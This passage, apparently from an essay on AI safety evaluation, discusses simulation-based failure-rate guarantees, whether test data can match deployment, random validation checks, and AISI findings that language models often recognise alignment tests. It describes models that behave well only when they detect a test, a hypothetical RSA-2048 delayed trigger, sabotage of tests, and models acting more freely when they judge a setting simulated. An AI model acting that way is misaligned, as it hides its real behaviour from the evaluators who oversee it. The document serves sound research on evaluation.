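4. Apply a failure test, such as whether the AI took control or somebody used it to cause a disaster.

If the environments are drawn independently from one distribution, the earlier calculation for rare bad runs applies, so a developer who sees no failures in 299 environments can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. The developer can also use simulation to observe long-term consequences that would be too dangerous to test in reality.

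The guarantee covers further draws from the same distribution, so it applies to the real world only if the real world is a plausible draw from that distribution. Kalai acknowledges this, but argues that a broad range of simulations is still better than one detailed simulation, which gives no guarantee if it is wrong.

The protection this breadth gives depends on how often the simulations resemble reality. If only 1% of the simulated environments share some important feature of the real world, and the process fails in exactly those, its failure rate is 1% in simulation and 100% in reality. More generally, if the simulator generates every kind of world at least $1/M$ times as often as it occurs in reality, a simulated failure rate of $\varepsilon$ means the real rate is at most $M\varepsilon$. With $M = 100$, showing that the real rate is at most 5% would take about 6,000 environments without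 a failure. If the simulator never generates some feature of reality, the simulated rate puts no limit on the real one.

Each environment needs its own complete training run, and Kalai lists efficiency among the open problems. A developer could save money by reusing one pretrained model in all the environments, but the results would again leave out the variation from pretraining. Simulators could also be too strict or too simple. There was no paper on the proposal at the time of the talk, in April 2025.

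### Can deployment ever match the test?

Alignment researchers have debated online whether deployment data can ever follow the same distribution as training data. Some argue that the two always differ in at least one way, because deployment comes later, and that a model could use this difference. Their standard example is RSA-2048, a number chosen because its prime factors are extremely hard to find. A model that behaved well until somebody published the factors would pass every test run before then.

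Others reply that only the test data need to match deployment. A developer can ensure this by drawing the test cases from deployment. The hospital could run its model on 10,000 X-rays over a year, then ask a radiologist to recheck 500 chosen at random. If the model's error rate is 12%, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, wherever the training data came from. The two sides disagree about whether this deserves a new name or is ordinary validation.

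They largely agreed on its limits. Random checks fail if the model can predict which cases people will check, and they measure only average performance. If a single mistake could be catastrophic, it may well be among the cases nobody checks. The checks also can't rule out a later change in behaviour, such as the one in the RSA-2048 example.

Some researchers propose a form of grouped cross-validation for tasks where nobody can check the answers. A developer would try a training technique in several similar fields where the answers are known, hold out a whole field each time, and use the results to predict how well the technique will work in the field where they can't be checked. One supporter expects this to work reasonably well unless the models sabotage the tests.

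### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use doesn't have to predict which cases people will check. Suppose it fails in 10% of situations it takes to be real and never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured failure rate is 1%, while its failure rate in deployment is 10%. Retraining with new seeds won't correct the average if the other models recognise the tests equally often.

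The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into this problem when it used simulated tasks to study how often language models take unauthorised actions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that in only 2% of samples, Anthropic's Mythos 5 considered in its written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. More recent Anthropic models considered this much more often, and took few or no unauthorised actions. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

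A model may also recognise more than its written reasoning shows. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the task was for, 45% of its answers identified the task as an alignment test.

A test can also overstate the danger, since a model that classifies its surroundings as simulated may act more freely because it predicts no real harm. In 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced text saying that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

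More realistic tests help somewhat. AISI built a tool that imitates a coding assistant at work inside an AI company, and models tested with it considered much less often that they might be in a test. But a model that doesn't mention a test may still be able to recognise one. In a separate study of whether models sabotage safety research, every model AISI tested could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real deployment data when prompted to.
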